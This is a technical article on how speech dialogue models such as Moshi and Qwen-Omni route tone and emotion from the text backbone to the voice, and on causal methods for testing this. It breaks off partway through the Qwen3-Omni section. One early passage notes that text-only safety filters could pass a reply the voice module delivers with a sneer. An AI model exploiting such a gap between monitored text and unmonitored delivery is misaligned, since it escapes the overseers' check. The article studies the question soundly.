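# Which component decides prosody and emotion in thinker-talker and inner-monologue speech models

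## How do these models turn a reply into a voice?

Spoken dialogue models take in speech and answer in speech. Examples are Moshi from the research lab Kyutai, the Qwen-Omni family from Alibaba, and GLM-4-Voice from Zhipu.AI and Tsinghua University. Each builds on a text language model and produces the words of its reply as text along with the sound. The work has three stages. The backbone, a large transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), handles the dialogue and predicts the text. A speech-token generator picks speech tokens, which are discrete codes that stand for short stretches of audio. A waveform renderer turns the codes into sound.

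The same words, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", can sound warm, flat, hurried or sarcastic. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. "Paralinguistic" is a wider term for everything the voice conveys beyond the words, including emotion, emphasis, whispering and laughter. Wording is the choice of words, and delivery is how a person or model voices them.

If the model chooses its delivery only after the text, someone who reads or trains the text stream alone learns little about how the model sounds and has little control over it. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) notes that safety filters can act on the text before it reaches the voice module. Such a filter would pass "I'm sorry to hear that" even if the voice module then said it with a sneer.

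### One reply, three stages

Suppose a user tells the model that their dog has died. The backbone generates its reply autoregressively, or one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of words and word pieces, a sampling step picks one, and that token joins the input for the next prediction. During each prediction, the transformer computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every layer and position. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024) reports hidden states of 4,096 numbers each in the backbone and a text vocabulary of 32,000 entries. Choosing one of 32,000 entries conveys at most 15 bits of information. The hidden state behind that choice can hold much more, such as whether the sentence will be sympathetic or dismissive, but these sizes don't guarantee that it encodes tone or that later stages use it.

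Next, the speech-token generator produces the audio codes for the reply. Moshi uses 12.5 frames per second with eight codes in each, so a reply lasting a second and a half needs about 19 frames, or some 150 codes. According to Défossez and colleagues, English speech needs only 3 to 4 text tokens per second, against 100 audio codes. The generator therefore has to choose 25 or more codes for every text token. Much of that choice concerns details the text leaves open, such as how long to hold the vowel in "sorry", whether the pitch falls at the end, and how breathy the voice is. This stage is usually autoregressive too, so a low, slow "I'm" becomes part of the context for everything after it.

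The renderer turns the 150 codes into a waveform, which at Moshi's sampling rate is 36,000 numbers. Moshi and Qwen3-Omni use a codec decoder, a network that maps codes directly to sound. The earlier model in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) uses two stages instead. A generative network called a flow-matching model turns random noise step by step into a plausible spectrogram (a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time), and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform. GLM-4-Voice also pairs flow matching with a vocoder. Because flow matching starts from noise, it can in principle give several renderings of the same codes, while a plain decoder gives only one.

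The stages differ greatly in size. In Qwen3-Omni, the backbone has 30 billion parameters, the main speech-token generator has 3 billion, a helper for the finer codes has 80 million, and the renderer has 200 million.

### Speech tokens and codecs

Language models handle raw audio poorly. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, trained a transformer of about 151 million parameters to predict audio one sample at a time. Its context of 2,048 samples covered 128 milliseconds, less than a single word. The output sounded vaguely like speech, but Volhejn could not make out any words, and generating ten seconds of audio took half an hour on a high-end AI chip.

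A neural codec shortens the sequence. Its encoder compresses the audio into one vector per frame, its quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list (the codebook), and its decoder rebuilds the audio from those entries. Each entry's position in the codebook is the speech token. Developers train the parts together so that the rebuilt audio resembles the original. When a model such as Moshi speaks, its transformers generate the tokens and the codec's decoder turns them into audio.

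A single codebook of manageable size tends to give crude sound. A common remedy is residual vector quantization, an older idea that entered neural codecs with Google's *SoundStream* (2021). The codec picks the entry in the first codebook nearest to the vector and subtracts it, leaving an error called the residual. It then picks the entry in the next codebook nearest to that residual, and repeats the process for each remaining codebook. The decoder reconstructs the sound from the sum of the chosen entries.

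Suppose the codec encodes single numbers instead of vectors. To encode 7.3, it picks 5 from a first codebook of 0, 5 and 10, which leaves 2.3. It then picks 2 from a second codebook of whole numbers from −2 to 2, which leaves 0.3. The decoder adds the two and gets 7, which is closer to 7.3 than 5 is. Volhejn points out that two codebooks of 1,024 entries each can distinguish about a million values this way. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the order as coarse to fine, with early codebooks mattering most and later ones adding detail.

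Mimi, the codec in Moshi, modifies this scheme. Défossez and colleagues trained its first codebook to imitate WavLM, a network already trained to represent speech in general. Seven more codebooks, which form their own residual stack, run in parallel with the first and encode the acoustics. Défossez and colleagues call the first codebook's codes semantic and the rest acoustic. They use "semantic" loosely, since they test those codes on how well they distinguish similar speech sounds, such as "beg" and "bag".

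Volhejn demonstrates this division by keeping a recording's semantic codes, discarding the others and having a language model fill them in again. Two runs gave the same words in completely different voices. Volhejn concludes that the semantic codes resemble text, which leaves out voice, intonation, timing and emotion. The result supports the claim about voice, though it rests on one clip and two regenerations judged by ear. But the semantic codes can hardly leave out timing, because there is one for every 80 milliseconds and their sequence roughly fixes when each sound starts and stops.

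*GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a single codebook instead of a stack. It gets its speech tokens from a quantizer inserted into the middle of a speech-recognition network, at 12.5 tokens per second. Each token carries 14 bits, while Mimi's eight codebooks carry 88 bits in a frame of the same length. A GLM-4-Voice token therefore specifies much less of the sound, and the renderer has to supply the rest.

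Mimi depends little on the language it encodes. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), a Hindi version of Moshi, left the codec frozen because it already reconstructed Hindi well enough, and trained only the transformers.

### What the model has to decide

In all of these designs, the backbone chooses the words of the reply, and the user's emotion can affect that choice. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *WavChat*, give the example of a user who asks what to do about a phone that won't turn on. If the user sounds cheerful, the reply might be about choosing a new phone; if the user sounds sad, it might offer sympathy and advice about repairs. But a model could adapt its wording in this way and still read both replies in an identical voice.

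More than one component could determine the overall emotion of the delivery. The backbone could select a sympathetic tone and encode it in the hidden states it passes on, or the speech-token generator could infer sympathy from the words "I'm sorry" and the conversation before them. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the speech-token generator adjusts prosody, loudness and emotion to context that the backbone provides. This description fits either account, because the context might specify the tone or only contain the information needed to choose one. Some developers make the choice explicit. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites Lucy and EMOVA, which use discrete emotion tokens to control the speech.

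Local emphasis and timing can vary independently of emotion. A sympathetic voice saying "sorry to hear that" can stress "sorry" or "that", and can pause before "to hear" or run straight on. The speech-token generator seems likely to control these choices, at least in part, since the length of a sound is the number of frames it fills. In Moshi, some of the timing is already present in the text stream, which is time-aligned with the audio and has padding tokens between words.

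Voice identity, meaning whose voice it is, shows how far developers can move a choice around.

- In Qwen3.5-Omni a separate prompt to the speech-token generator specifies the voice.
- In the small open model of the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), speaker control sits among the audio codes and not in the text stream.
- Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-Voice's renderer on recordings of one speaker, so there the last stage has a voice built in.
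- Défossez and colleagues gave Moshi its voice through training data, synthetic speech modelled on a single actor. That was enough to keep the voice constant almost without exception, with no control at all while the model runs.

The last element is fine acoustic detail, such as breath noise, roughness and room reverberation. In Qwen3-Omni, the later codebooks encode this detail, so the renderer can be a light convolutional network. With sparser tokens, the renderer must generate more of the detail itself. People hear emotion partly through breathiness and strain, so fine detail can't be cleanly separated from delivery.

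### Three wirings and a cascade

The designs differ in what the speech-token generator has to work with. A formula from *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on training such models, puts them on a common footing. For all of them the log-probability of a reply splits into two sums:

$$\log P(y^T, y^S \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(y^T_i \mid c^T_i) + \sum_j \log P(y^S_j \mid c^S_j)$$

Here $x$ is the input, the $y^T_i$ are the text tokens, the $y^S_j$ are the speech tokens, and each $c$ is the context available for that prediction. The text sum covers wording. The speech sum covers both delivery and wording, because the speech tokens have to contain the words too. If a separate generator produces the speech tokens, anything about tone that the backbone passes to it must go through $c^S_j$. The formula doesn't include the renderer's contribution.

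**Thinker and Talker.** In the Qwen-Omni models, the backbone, or Thinker, predicts only text. A separate, smaller transformer, the Talker, generates the speech tokens from that text and from internal features of the Thinker (the choice of features has changed between versions). *Towards Efficient Speech-Text Jointly Decoding within One Speech Language Model* (2025) credits this separation with keeping speech prediction from interfering with the Thinker's text ability, and likens the Talker to a "pseudo TTS module" (TTS stands for text-to-speech). The design is still used in *XBot-Omni* (2026), a model for robots whose speech component follows the Talker of Qwen3.5-Omni.

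Moshi's backbone, the Temporal Transformer, runs once per frame and outputs one context vector. A linear layer predicts the next text token from that vector, and these tokens, time-aligned with the audio, form Moshi's inner monologue. A small Depth Transformer uses the same vector and the text token to predict the frame's audio codes, one codebook after another. The backbone receives all the codes at the next frame, so it has a record of how its own voice has sounded so far. A Thinker that handles only text has no such record for the sentence it is producing.

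GLM-4-Voice interleaves text and speech in one transformer, with speech tokens added to its vocabulary. It alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, which make about two seconds of audio. "I'm sorry to hear that" fits in the first 13 text tokens, so the model writes the whole sentence before it produces any sound. The transformer is both the backbone and the speech-token generator, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two sets the tone. We can still ask how much the transformer and the renderer each contribute, and which of the transformer's layers are responsible.

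In a cascade, the older arrangement, a speech recognizer transcribes the user, a language model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. These components pass each other only plain text. The synthesizer receives "I'm sorry to hear that" without what the user said about the dog or the sound of their shaking voice, so it has to infer a tone from those five words. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks but note that it fails where meaning depends on more than the words, as with sarcasm. Developers can partly make up for this by sending a style label with the text. Ji and colleagues describe one such system, Spoken-LLM, whose language model outputs tags such as "cheerful" and "fast" to guide the synthesizer. Without such a label, the synthesizer determines the delivery, and the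 language model influences it only through its choice of words.

The integrated models all have connections that could carry more than text, but how much more they do carry is disputed. According to *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), both the interleaved and the Thinker-Talker designs in effect treat the text as a script for synthesis. Wang and colleagues attribute flat prosody to the hidden states, which are trained to predict text and which they argue are poorly suited to expressive speech. Volhejn wrote in October 2025 that speech-native models, including Qwen and Moshi, were either less capable than text models or behaved like wrappers around text models. The evidence was that when a user asks in a high-pitched voice whether their voice is high or low, these models cannot tell. However, that test concerns what a model picks up from the user, and a model that misses the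 user's pitch could still choose a tone of its own.

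## What would show that one component decides the tone of voice?

Saying that a component "decides" the tone of voice can mean at least four things: that it holds information about the emotion, that changing it changes the emotion, that it narrows several possible deliveries to one, or that it limits what the voice can express. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a component while the others are false.

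### Four meanings of "decides"

A component can carry information about emotion without deciding the tone of voice. In a cascade, the language model's hidden states after a user says their dog died surely differ from those after a user complains that their phone won't turn on, and a simple classifier could probably tell them apart. But if the model answers "I'm sorry to hear that" in both cases, the synthesizer receives only that text, so the emotional information in the hidden states can't affect how the voice delivers it.

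A component can change the tone of voice without containing any information about which tone suits the reply. For example, a playback control that slows the finished audio and lowers its pitch can make almost any reply sound gloomier, but it contains nothing about the conversation and, at its normal setting, has no effect on which delivery is chosen. When an experimenter edits some neurons and the voice turns sad, the model might normally use those neurons to sound sad, or they might be more like the playback control, able to change the tone but not normally involved in choosing it.

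Selection is easiest to see in a random draw. Suppose the speech-token generator gives equal probability to a warm first code and a brisk one. A random number determines which is drawn, and the rest of the sentence keeps that tone because each code becomes context for the next. The source of random numbers contains no information about the dog and rules nothing out, but it still selects the tone. Selection usually brings leverage, since forcing the other draw would change the voice. The exception is a model with a later stage that would have turned a brisk draw warm anyway. In that case, the draw still selected the tone on this occasion, but overriding it would make no audible difference.

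A component can also limit the tone of voice without deciding it. For example, a codec trained without any whispering may have no combination of codes that decodes to a whisper, but it contains no information about how a particular reply should sound. The limit matters only when an earlier stage specifies a sound the codec can't produce, so switching to a codec that can whisper would not change a reply that was never going to be whispered.

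A fairly direct test of selection is to hold a component's input fixed, run it many times, and listen to how much the emotion varies. If fifty runs on the same backbone output all sound sympathetic, this suggests that the backbone determined the sympathetic tone. If half of them sound brisk, a later stage is determining the tone. Volhejn's regenerated clips were a small test of this kind. However, a generator that reads everything in the same cheerful voice also shows no variation, even if nothing in its input specified a cheerful tone. To detect this, the experimenter has to give the same input to a different generator, such as one trained on another actor.

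The selection claim matters most to people who train or monitor the text stream, because it concerns whether the tone is still undecided once the backbone has finished. People who want to control the voice mainly need leverage.

### Routes from the conversation to the voice

If the user talks about the dog in a shaking voice and the model replies gently, the conversation could have produced that delivery in several ways.

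The backbone can affect the tone of voice through the words it chooses. If it produces "I'm so sorry", the audio module reads such words gently in any conversation. The backbone can also affect the tone through the hidden states it passes on, which may differ between a sad conversation and a cheerful one even when the words are the same. If designers give the audio module its own access to the user's speech, the module could also respond to a shaking voice without relying on the backbone.

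The audio module also has a default style, which it learned from its training recordings. For example, it may sound gentle in every conversation because the actor in those recordings did. This style doesn't depend on the conversation, so it cancels out when an experimenter subtracts one conversation's score from another's. An experiment could therefore trace the whole difference between a sad reply and a neutral one to the backbone, even if most of the tone a listener hears came from those recordings.

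Mohanty (2026), in *Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech*, draws the routes in a simpler system as a graph. Emotion label, text and speaker identity all influence prosody, defined as duration, pitch and energy, and prosody influences the speech. Another arrow runs directly from emotion to speech and represents effects that those three measures miss, such as a change in voice quality. To isolate this direct effect, Mohanty keeps the prosody fixed, gives the decoder a different emotion label, and measures how much the output changes. The result depends on which features the experimenter counts as prosody. If breathiness were included, part of the direct effect would become indirect.

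In a spoken dialogue model, the words and the hidden states are harder to separate, because the backbone computes its hidden states partly from the words it has already produced. Hidden states copied from a different reply therefore carry information about that reply's words. An experimenter can avoid this problem by forcing the text, which means fixing the words the backbone produces. The experimenter writes one script for a sad conversation and another for a neutral one, then runs the backbone on each script after each conversation. Comparing runs with the same script but different conversations shows what the hidden states contribute beyond the words, and comparing runs with the same conversation but different scripts shows what the script contributes, including its effect on the hidden states. If the audio module also receives the user's speech directly, that input has to stay the same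 in every run.

### Total effects, route-specific effects and recovery

Write $Y(w, h)$ for the emotion score of the finished voice. Here $w$ is 1 if the words come from the sad script and 0 if they come from the neutral one, and $h$ does the same for the conversation behind the hidden states. The total effect is the whole difference between the two ordinary runs:

$$TE = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

We measure a route-specific effect by changing one route and holding the other fixed. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this idea to language models, splitting the effect of an edited prompt into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that bypasses it. We can measure the effect of the hidden states in two ways. Putting the sad hidden states into the neutral run gives $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$, and replacing the sad run's hidden states with neutral ones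 gives $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different tests, because the first shows whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour and the second shows whether the behaviour needs it.

Raw differences are hard to compare across emotions and models, so researchers often divide by the total gap. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, use this recovery score, with text and speaker fixed:

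$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{baseline}}}{Y_{\text{source}} - Y_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline is the neutral run, the source is the emotional run, and the patched run is the neutral run with some internal values copied in from the source. A recovery score of 0 means the copied values had no effect, and a score of 1 means they closed the whole gap between the baseline and the source. A score above 1 means the patched run overshot the source, and a negative score means it moved away from the source. The removal score measures the reverse, the effect of copying neutral values into the emotional run. Both scores become unreliable when the gap is small. If the emotional voice scores only 0.02 above the neutral one, measurement noise of 0.02 can move the recovery score by 1.

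### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a voice sounds sympathetic. The four runs score as follows. All of these figures are invented.

| Words | Hidden states | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.10 |
| Sad | Neutral | 0.25 |
| Neutral | Sad | 0.40 |
| Sad | Sad | 0.70 |

The total effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Swapping only the words adds 0.15, a recovery score of 25%. Swapping only the hidden states adds 0.30, or 50%. Starting from the sad run instead, restoring the neutral words removes 0.30, or 50% of the effect, and restoring the neutral hidden states removes 0.45, or 75%. So an experimenter could truthfully report that the hidden states account for half of the effect or three quarters of it, depending on which run they started from.

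The gap between these answers comes from an interaction. If the two routes simply added up, swapping both would raise the score by 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. It actually rises by 0.60. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general formula for the leftover, which here is:

$$INT = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 0.70 - 0.25 - 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.15$$

Sad words are worth 0.15 when the hidden states are neutral and 0.30 when they are sad. The extra 0.15 belongs to the combination.

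The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the combined effect of 0.60 between the words and the hidden states. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. The words contribute 0.15 when added first and 0.30 when added second, so their share is 0.225. The hidden states contribute 0.30 or 0.45, so their share is 0.375. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) states that this is the only attribution that satisfies four axioms: shares sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything gets zero, and shares add up when two games are combined into one. These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but with two routes they split the interaction equally, and nothing inside the model corresponds to that split.

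Two more invented models show that equal Shapley shares can hide different behavior. In the first, either route is enough for a sympathetic voice, so the score is 0.10 with neither route and 0.70 with one or both. In the second, the voice needs both routes, so the score is 0.70 with both and 0.10 otherwise. Each route gets a Shapley share of 0.30 in both models, but removing one route changes nothing in the first and removes the sympathy entirely in the second. The interaction distinguishes them, because it is −0.60 in the first and +0.60 in the second. It also explains why one kind of test is not enough. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding one route at a time finds nothing when the model needs both, and that removing one at a time finds nothing when either is enough.

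In cases like these, there is no single answer to which component decides the tone of voice. The four scores describe the model completely for these two routes, and any single percentage loses some of that information. Testing three routes would take eight runs.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. On a log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the words in the first example add 1.10, the hidden states add 1.79, and both together add 3.04. The interaction is then 0.15, or 5% of the total, compared with 25% on the probability scale. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer log-odds for locating components, because the same internal push can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the corruption method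 could change the conclusions.

No choice of scale guarantees that the separate effects will add up to the total. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that direct and indirect effects are sure to do so only in linear models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the possible size of the interaction grows with the distance between the two runs' internal values. When their prompts differed by a single word, adding and removing components ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). With more distant prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. Speech experiments that compare very different conversations, such as one about a dead dog and one about a holiday, are therefore likely to produce sizeable interactions.

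### Reading information out of hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as emotion, from hidden states. A high score shows that the hidden states contain information about that property. But words carry a good deal of information about prosody, and the hidden states contain the words, so a probe could score well by relying on the words alone.

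Information theory offers a way to subtract them. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A pitch that is equally likely to be high or low has 1 bit of it. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) and *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025) measure how much the words $W$ reveal about prosody $P$ as the drop in entropy:

$$I(P; W) = H(P) - H(P \mid W)$$

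For speech models the more useful quantity is what the hidden states $S$ add beyond the words:

$$I(P; S \mid W) = H(P \mid W) - H(P \mid W, S)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that pitch starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The words alone reduce it to 0.70, the hidden states alone to 0.65, and the two together to 0.60. An ordinary probe on the hidden states would show a gain of 0.35 bits, but the hidden states add only 0.10 bits once the words are known. Subtracting the words' separate gain of 0.30 from the hidden states' 0.35 gives 0.05, which is too low because each source contains some information about pitch that the other lacks.

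*Conditional probing* (2021) tests whether hidden states contain information that the words don't. Researchers train one probe on the words plus a block of zeros, train another on the words plus the hidden states, and compare the two scores. The baseline should include the whole sentence, because if it includes only the current word, the hidden states can raise the score merely by storing the other words.

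Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, treats the score available from simple inputs as a floor and the best score that the model's full input allows as a ceiling, then judges a probe by how far it gets from one to the other. Garg applied this to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only short word sequences from the conversation reached 92 to 98%, so the probes' accuracy is almost no evidence of what the model represents. For a generated voice, the ceiling is also below a perfect score, because random sampling adds variation that no earlier hidden state could predict.

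A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Garg describes a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 74%, below a floor of 80%, but one for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99%. The model had encoded the information in a form that the first set of labels didn't match. Emotion categories such as "happy" and "sad" could be just as poor a match for how a speech model represents emotion.

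Even a probe that scores above the floor cannot show that later stages use the information it finds. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) describes a model that called every clip a statement, although its hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly. A more modest use of probes is to decide where to intervene. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) steers a text-to-speech model at the layers where a probe separates emotions best. That is a reasonable guess about where steering will work, and the intervention then tests it.

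### Changing the model while it runs

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates speech. The direction is often the average hidden state for sad speech minus the average for neutral speech. If the voice turns sad, changing the hidden states at that point can change the emotion. This does not show that the model normally gets its sadness from there, because a strong enough edit can make the voice sad even if it does not. Peng and Nuchged caution that the strength of such edits is not calibrated to natural use. Their strongest edits also moved some examples of the opposite class across the boundary between classes.

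A push of the same size in a random direction is a good control, because it shows the effect of disturbance alone. The push being tested can also be compared with another intervention that has a similar internal effect. Du and colleagues set their steering to shift an internal measure of emotion about as much as patching selected components did, but the steering changed pitch only 17 to 27% as much. Changing the tone through the backbone doesn't rule out changing it through the audio module too, because a signal that passes through both can be changed in either.

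Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another, so each inserted value comes from a real run. The main risk is misreading a patch made late in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component moves "Nobel" to where the model needs it, and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the later neuron alone brings back the answer, because its value already includes the earlier component's work. Similarly, copying every speech token from a sad run into a neutral one would probably reproduce most of the sad pitch and timing. That would show that the tone passes through the tokens, but not whether the backbone, the speech-token generator or a random draw chose it. Path patching gives a more specific result by letting the copied value reach only one later component.

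A similar test swaps the inputs to whole modules. In *CoCoEmo*, Wang and colleagues tested systems in which a language model generates speech tokens and a flow-matching renderer turns them into sound. Both modules take a reference for the emotion. They gave an emotional reference to the language model and a neutral one to the renderer, then reversed the two. This compares the modules directly but not equally, because the renderer receives tokens that already fix much of the timing, which leaves it less room to show an effect. To detect an interaction between the modules, the experimenter also has to score the two runs in which both receive the same reference. If a dialogue model takes no emotional reference, the experimenter has to exchange hidden states or tokens instead.

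Ablation removes a component or a connection, often by replacing its values with zeros or an average. If the voice then goes flat, the model needed that component for something, but not necessarily for emotion. If an experimenter zeroes the hidden states that reach the speech-token generator, a flat voice could mean that those states carried the emotion, or that the generator broke down because it had never received a row of zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using values from a matched run instead of zeros. With hidden states from a neutral conversation, the generator still gets everything it needs to produce speech, and only the difference between the conversations is removed. It also helps to check whether the speech is still intelligible.

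All these interventions can push a model outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose normal hidden states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$, and an intervention combines the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$. Both points are normal, but the combination $(r, r)$ lies about $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Often the difference has no effect on the later layers. In other cases the abnormal state activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, and the model gives the expected answer for a reason unrelated to its normal processing.

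Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by planting such pathways in four text models, where they stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Distance from the nearest normal states, the obvious warning sign, was worse than chance at identifying the bad interventions on one of their two tasks. They instead held later units within their normal ranges and checked whether the effect survived. This worked well when individual units left their ranges, and less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one task and one kind of search, so researchers can't assume the problem is absent. The mixed runs in the worked example are vulnerable to this problem because grief-stricken hidden states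 rarely occur alongside breezy words in training.

Backup routes cause the opposite error by making an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, in which other components compensate when researchers disable one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that restoring one attention head alone in GPT-2 raised the model's preference for the right answer by 2.58, but removing it from the intact model lowered that preference by only 0.29.

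In speech models, the audio module can also infer tone from the words. If the script contains "I'm so sorry", the module can read it gently whatever the hidden states contain, so removing them will seem to have little effect on tone. A bland script such as "I see, tell me more" gives the module much less information about which tone to use.

### Retraining with a part frozen

Researchers can also freeze one part of a model, train the rest, and see what the voice learns to express. Suppose they train a new speech-token generator on a frozen backbone, and it learns to sound sad in the right conversations even when the words stay the same. If the generator has no other access to the user's speech, the backbone's hidden states must contain enough information to choose that tone, though the original generator may not have used it. Failure is harder to interpret, because too little data or poor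 training could also cause it.

Freezing the renderer tests limits instead. Moshi's frozen codec coped with Hindi, for example, but it might still fail on a Hindi whisper.

Training can even remove the direct route from the emotion label to the output. Mohanty penalizes any change in the output when the emotion label changes and the prosody stays fixed, which pushes the decoder to ignore the label. Success would show that a model can work without the direct route, but not how much an ordinary model relies on it.

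### Scoring the emotion

Most of these experiments score how the voice sounds, often with an emotion classifier, but the words spoken can easily skew the classifier's output. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models using only the words can match and sometimes beat acoustic models at recognizing emotion. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, report that generative speech models tend to infer emotion from the text and ignore the voice. They also found that current recognizers don't generalize to synthesized speech, the only kind these experiments produce.

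In the worked example, the 0.15 gain from swapping the words could therefore come from the classifier responding to the words, with no change in delivery. The hidden-state comparison is safer because forced text removes this problem when both runs use the same script. For the word comparison, an experimenter should first check the classifier on speech whose words and voice disagree. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) uses a suitable design, in which speech synthesizers read each of 104 emotional sentences in four emotions, only one of which fits the words. A classifier that relies on the words will get the other three wrong.

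Another common score compares the internal representations that an emotion model computes for two recordings. *The False Resonance* (2026) found that these scores matched human judgments only 52 to 65% of the time, even with fine-tuned versions of the emotion model. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

Silence can distort scores too. *The Effect of Silence Feature in Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition* (2020) reviews evidence that pauses affect which emotions people hear, along with earlier work in which removing silence improved automatic recognition. An intervention that makes a model stop early or leave a long gap at the end could therefore change the score without changing the spoken part. Pauses within a sentence are part of prosody, so it makes sense to trim silence only from the start and end of the recording, and to report the amount of silence separately.

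Direct measurements of pitch, loudness and speaking rate avoid the classifier's biases, but they don't identify an emotion by themselves, since anger and happiness can both raise the pitch. Human listeners can identify it if they hear the same words in every condition and don't know which run produced each recording.

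## What does the Talker receive from the Thinker in the Qwen-Omni models?

A component can influence the voice only through the model's connections, so the architecture rules out some answers without any experiments. The Qwen team changed what the backbone (the Thinker) passes to the speech-token generator (the Talker) more than once between March 2025 and September 2026, so a result about one generation of Qwen-Omni may not hold for the next.

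Information seems to run one way in all of these models. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running large models, describes Qwen3-Omni as a pipeline in which the Thinker supplies the Talker and the Talker supplies the renderer. According to a guide from the software company Red Hat (2026), a request for text alone runs only the Thinker. The Thinker also seems to have no direct link to the renderer, since none of the Qwen team's four reports describes one. Anything the Thinker contributes to the delivery therefore has to show up in the speech tokens.

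### Qwen2.5-Omni: hidden states for tone, tokens for pronunciation

In Qwen2.5-Omni (March 2025), the Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states and the embeddings of the text tokens that the Thinker sampled. An embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for a token, so "sorry" has the same embedding in an apology and in a sarcastic remark. The hidden state for "sorry" can differ between the two because it depends on all the preceding context. The Talker also has access to the Thinker's conversation history.

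The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a reason for each input. The Talker starts speaking before the Thinker has finished writing, so it has to anticipate the tone and attitude of text that doesn't exist yet, and the report argues that the hidden states convey this implicitly. The Talker also needs the token embeddings to know which word to say, because hidden states mainly reflect meaning and can be very similar for words that sound nothing alike.

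The team published no speeds for this model, but theoretical figures for its successor in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* suggest that the Talker has to anticipate upcoming text mostly at the start of a reply. With a single user, the first sound follows the first text token by about 74 milliseconds. The Thinker generates 75 tokens per second, so it produces five or six tokens in that gap, or roughly "I'm sorry to hear that". English speech uses only 3 to 4 text tokens per second, according to Défossez and colleagues, so the text of a ten-second reply is complete in about half a second. Even so, if the Talker starts in the wrong tone, the mistake is hard to undo. The calculation also assumes that the Talker reads the text as soon as it is available, which the report doesn't specify.

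In this design, the Thinker can affect the delivery through its words and hidden states, and the Talker has enough of the conversation to infer a tone by itself. The Thinker could therefore set the tone, but the design alone doesn't show that it does. To find out more, other researchers have since changed neurons in this model and trained new links on top of its Thinker.

### Qwen3-Omni removes the text states

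In Qwen3-Omni (September 2025), the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's representations of text. It receives the earlier text and the current reply as tokens, plus features of any audio, images or video in the conversation. The "Qwen3-Omni Technical Report" states in one passage that the Talker uses only audio and visual features, but a later passage also lists the streamed text of the reply, which the Talker clearly needs.

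People who run the model sometimes describe the Talker's input differently. Red Hat's guide describes the Talker as generating codes from the Thinker's hidden states, and vLLM lists "hidden states and embeddings" as the Talker's input. These accounts are compatible with the report if the hidden states belong to the audio and video and the embeddings to the text. That reading fits the team's description of streaming, in which the Thinker's output representations go to the Talker as soon as the Thinker has processed a chunk of the user's input.

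If the reading is right, three things follow for the tone of voice.

The hidden states that still reach the Talker come from the user's turn, so the Thinker computes them before it starts its reply. They could contain an early plan, such as a sympathetic tone. But if the reply shifts from sympathy to a gentle joke in its third sentence, the Talker can only pick up that shift from the words. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, the Talker receives hidden states that change with every token of the reply.

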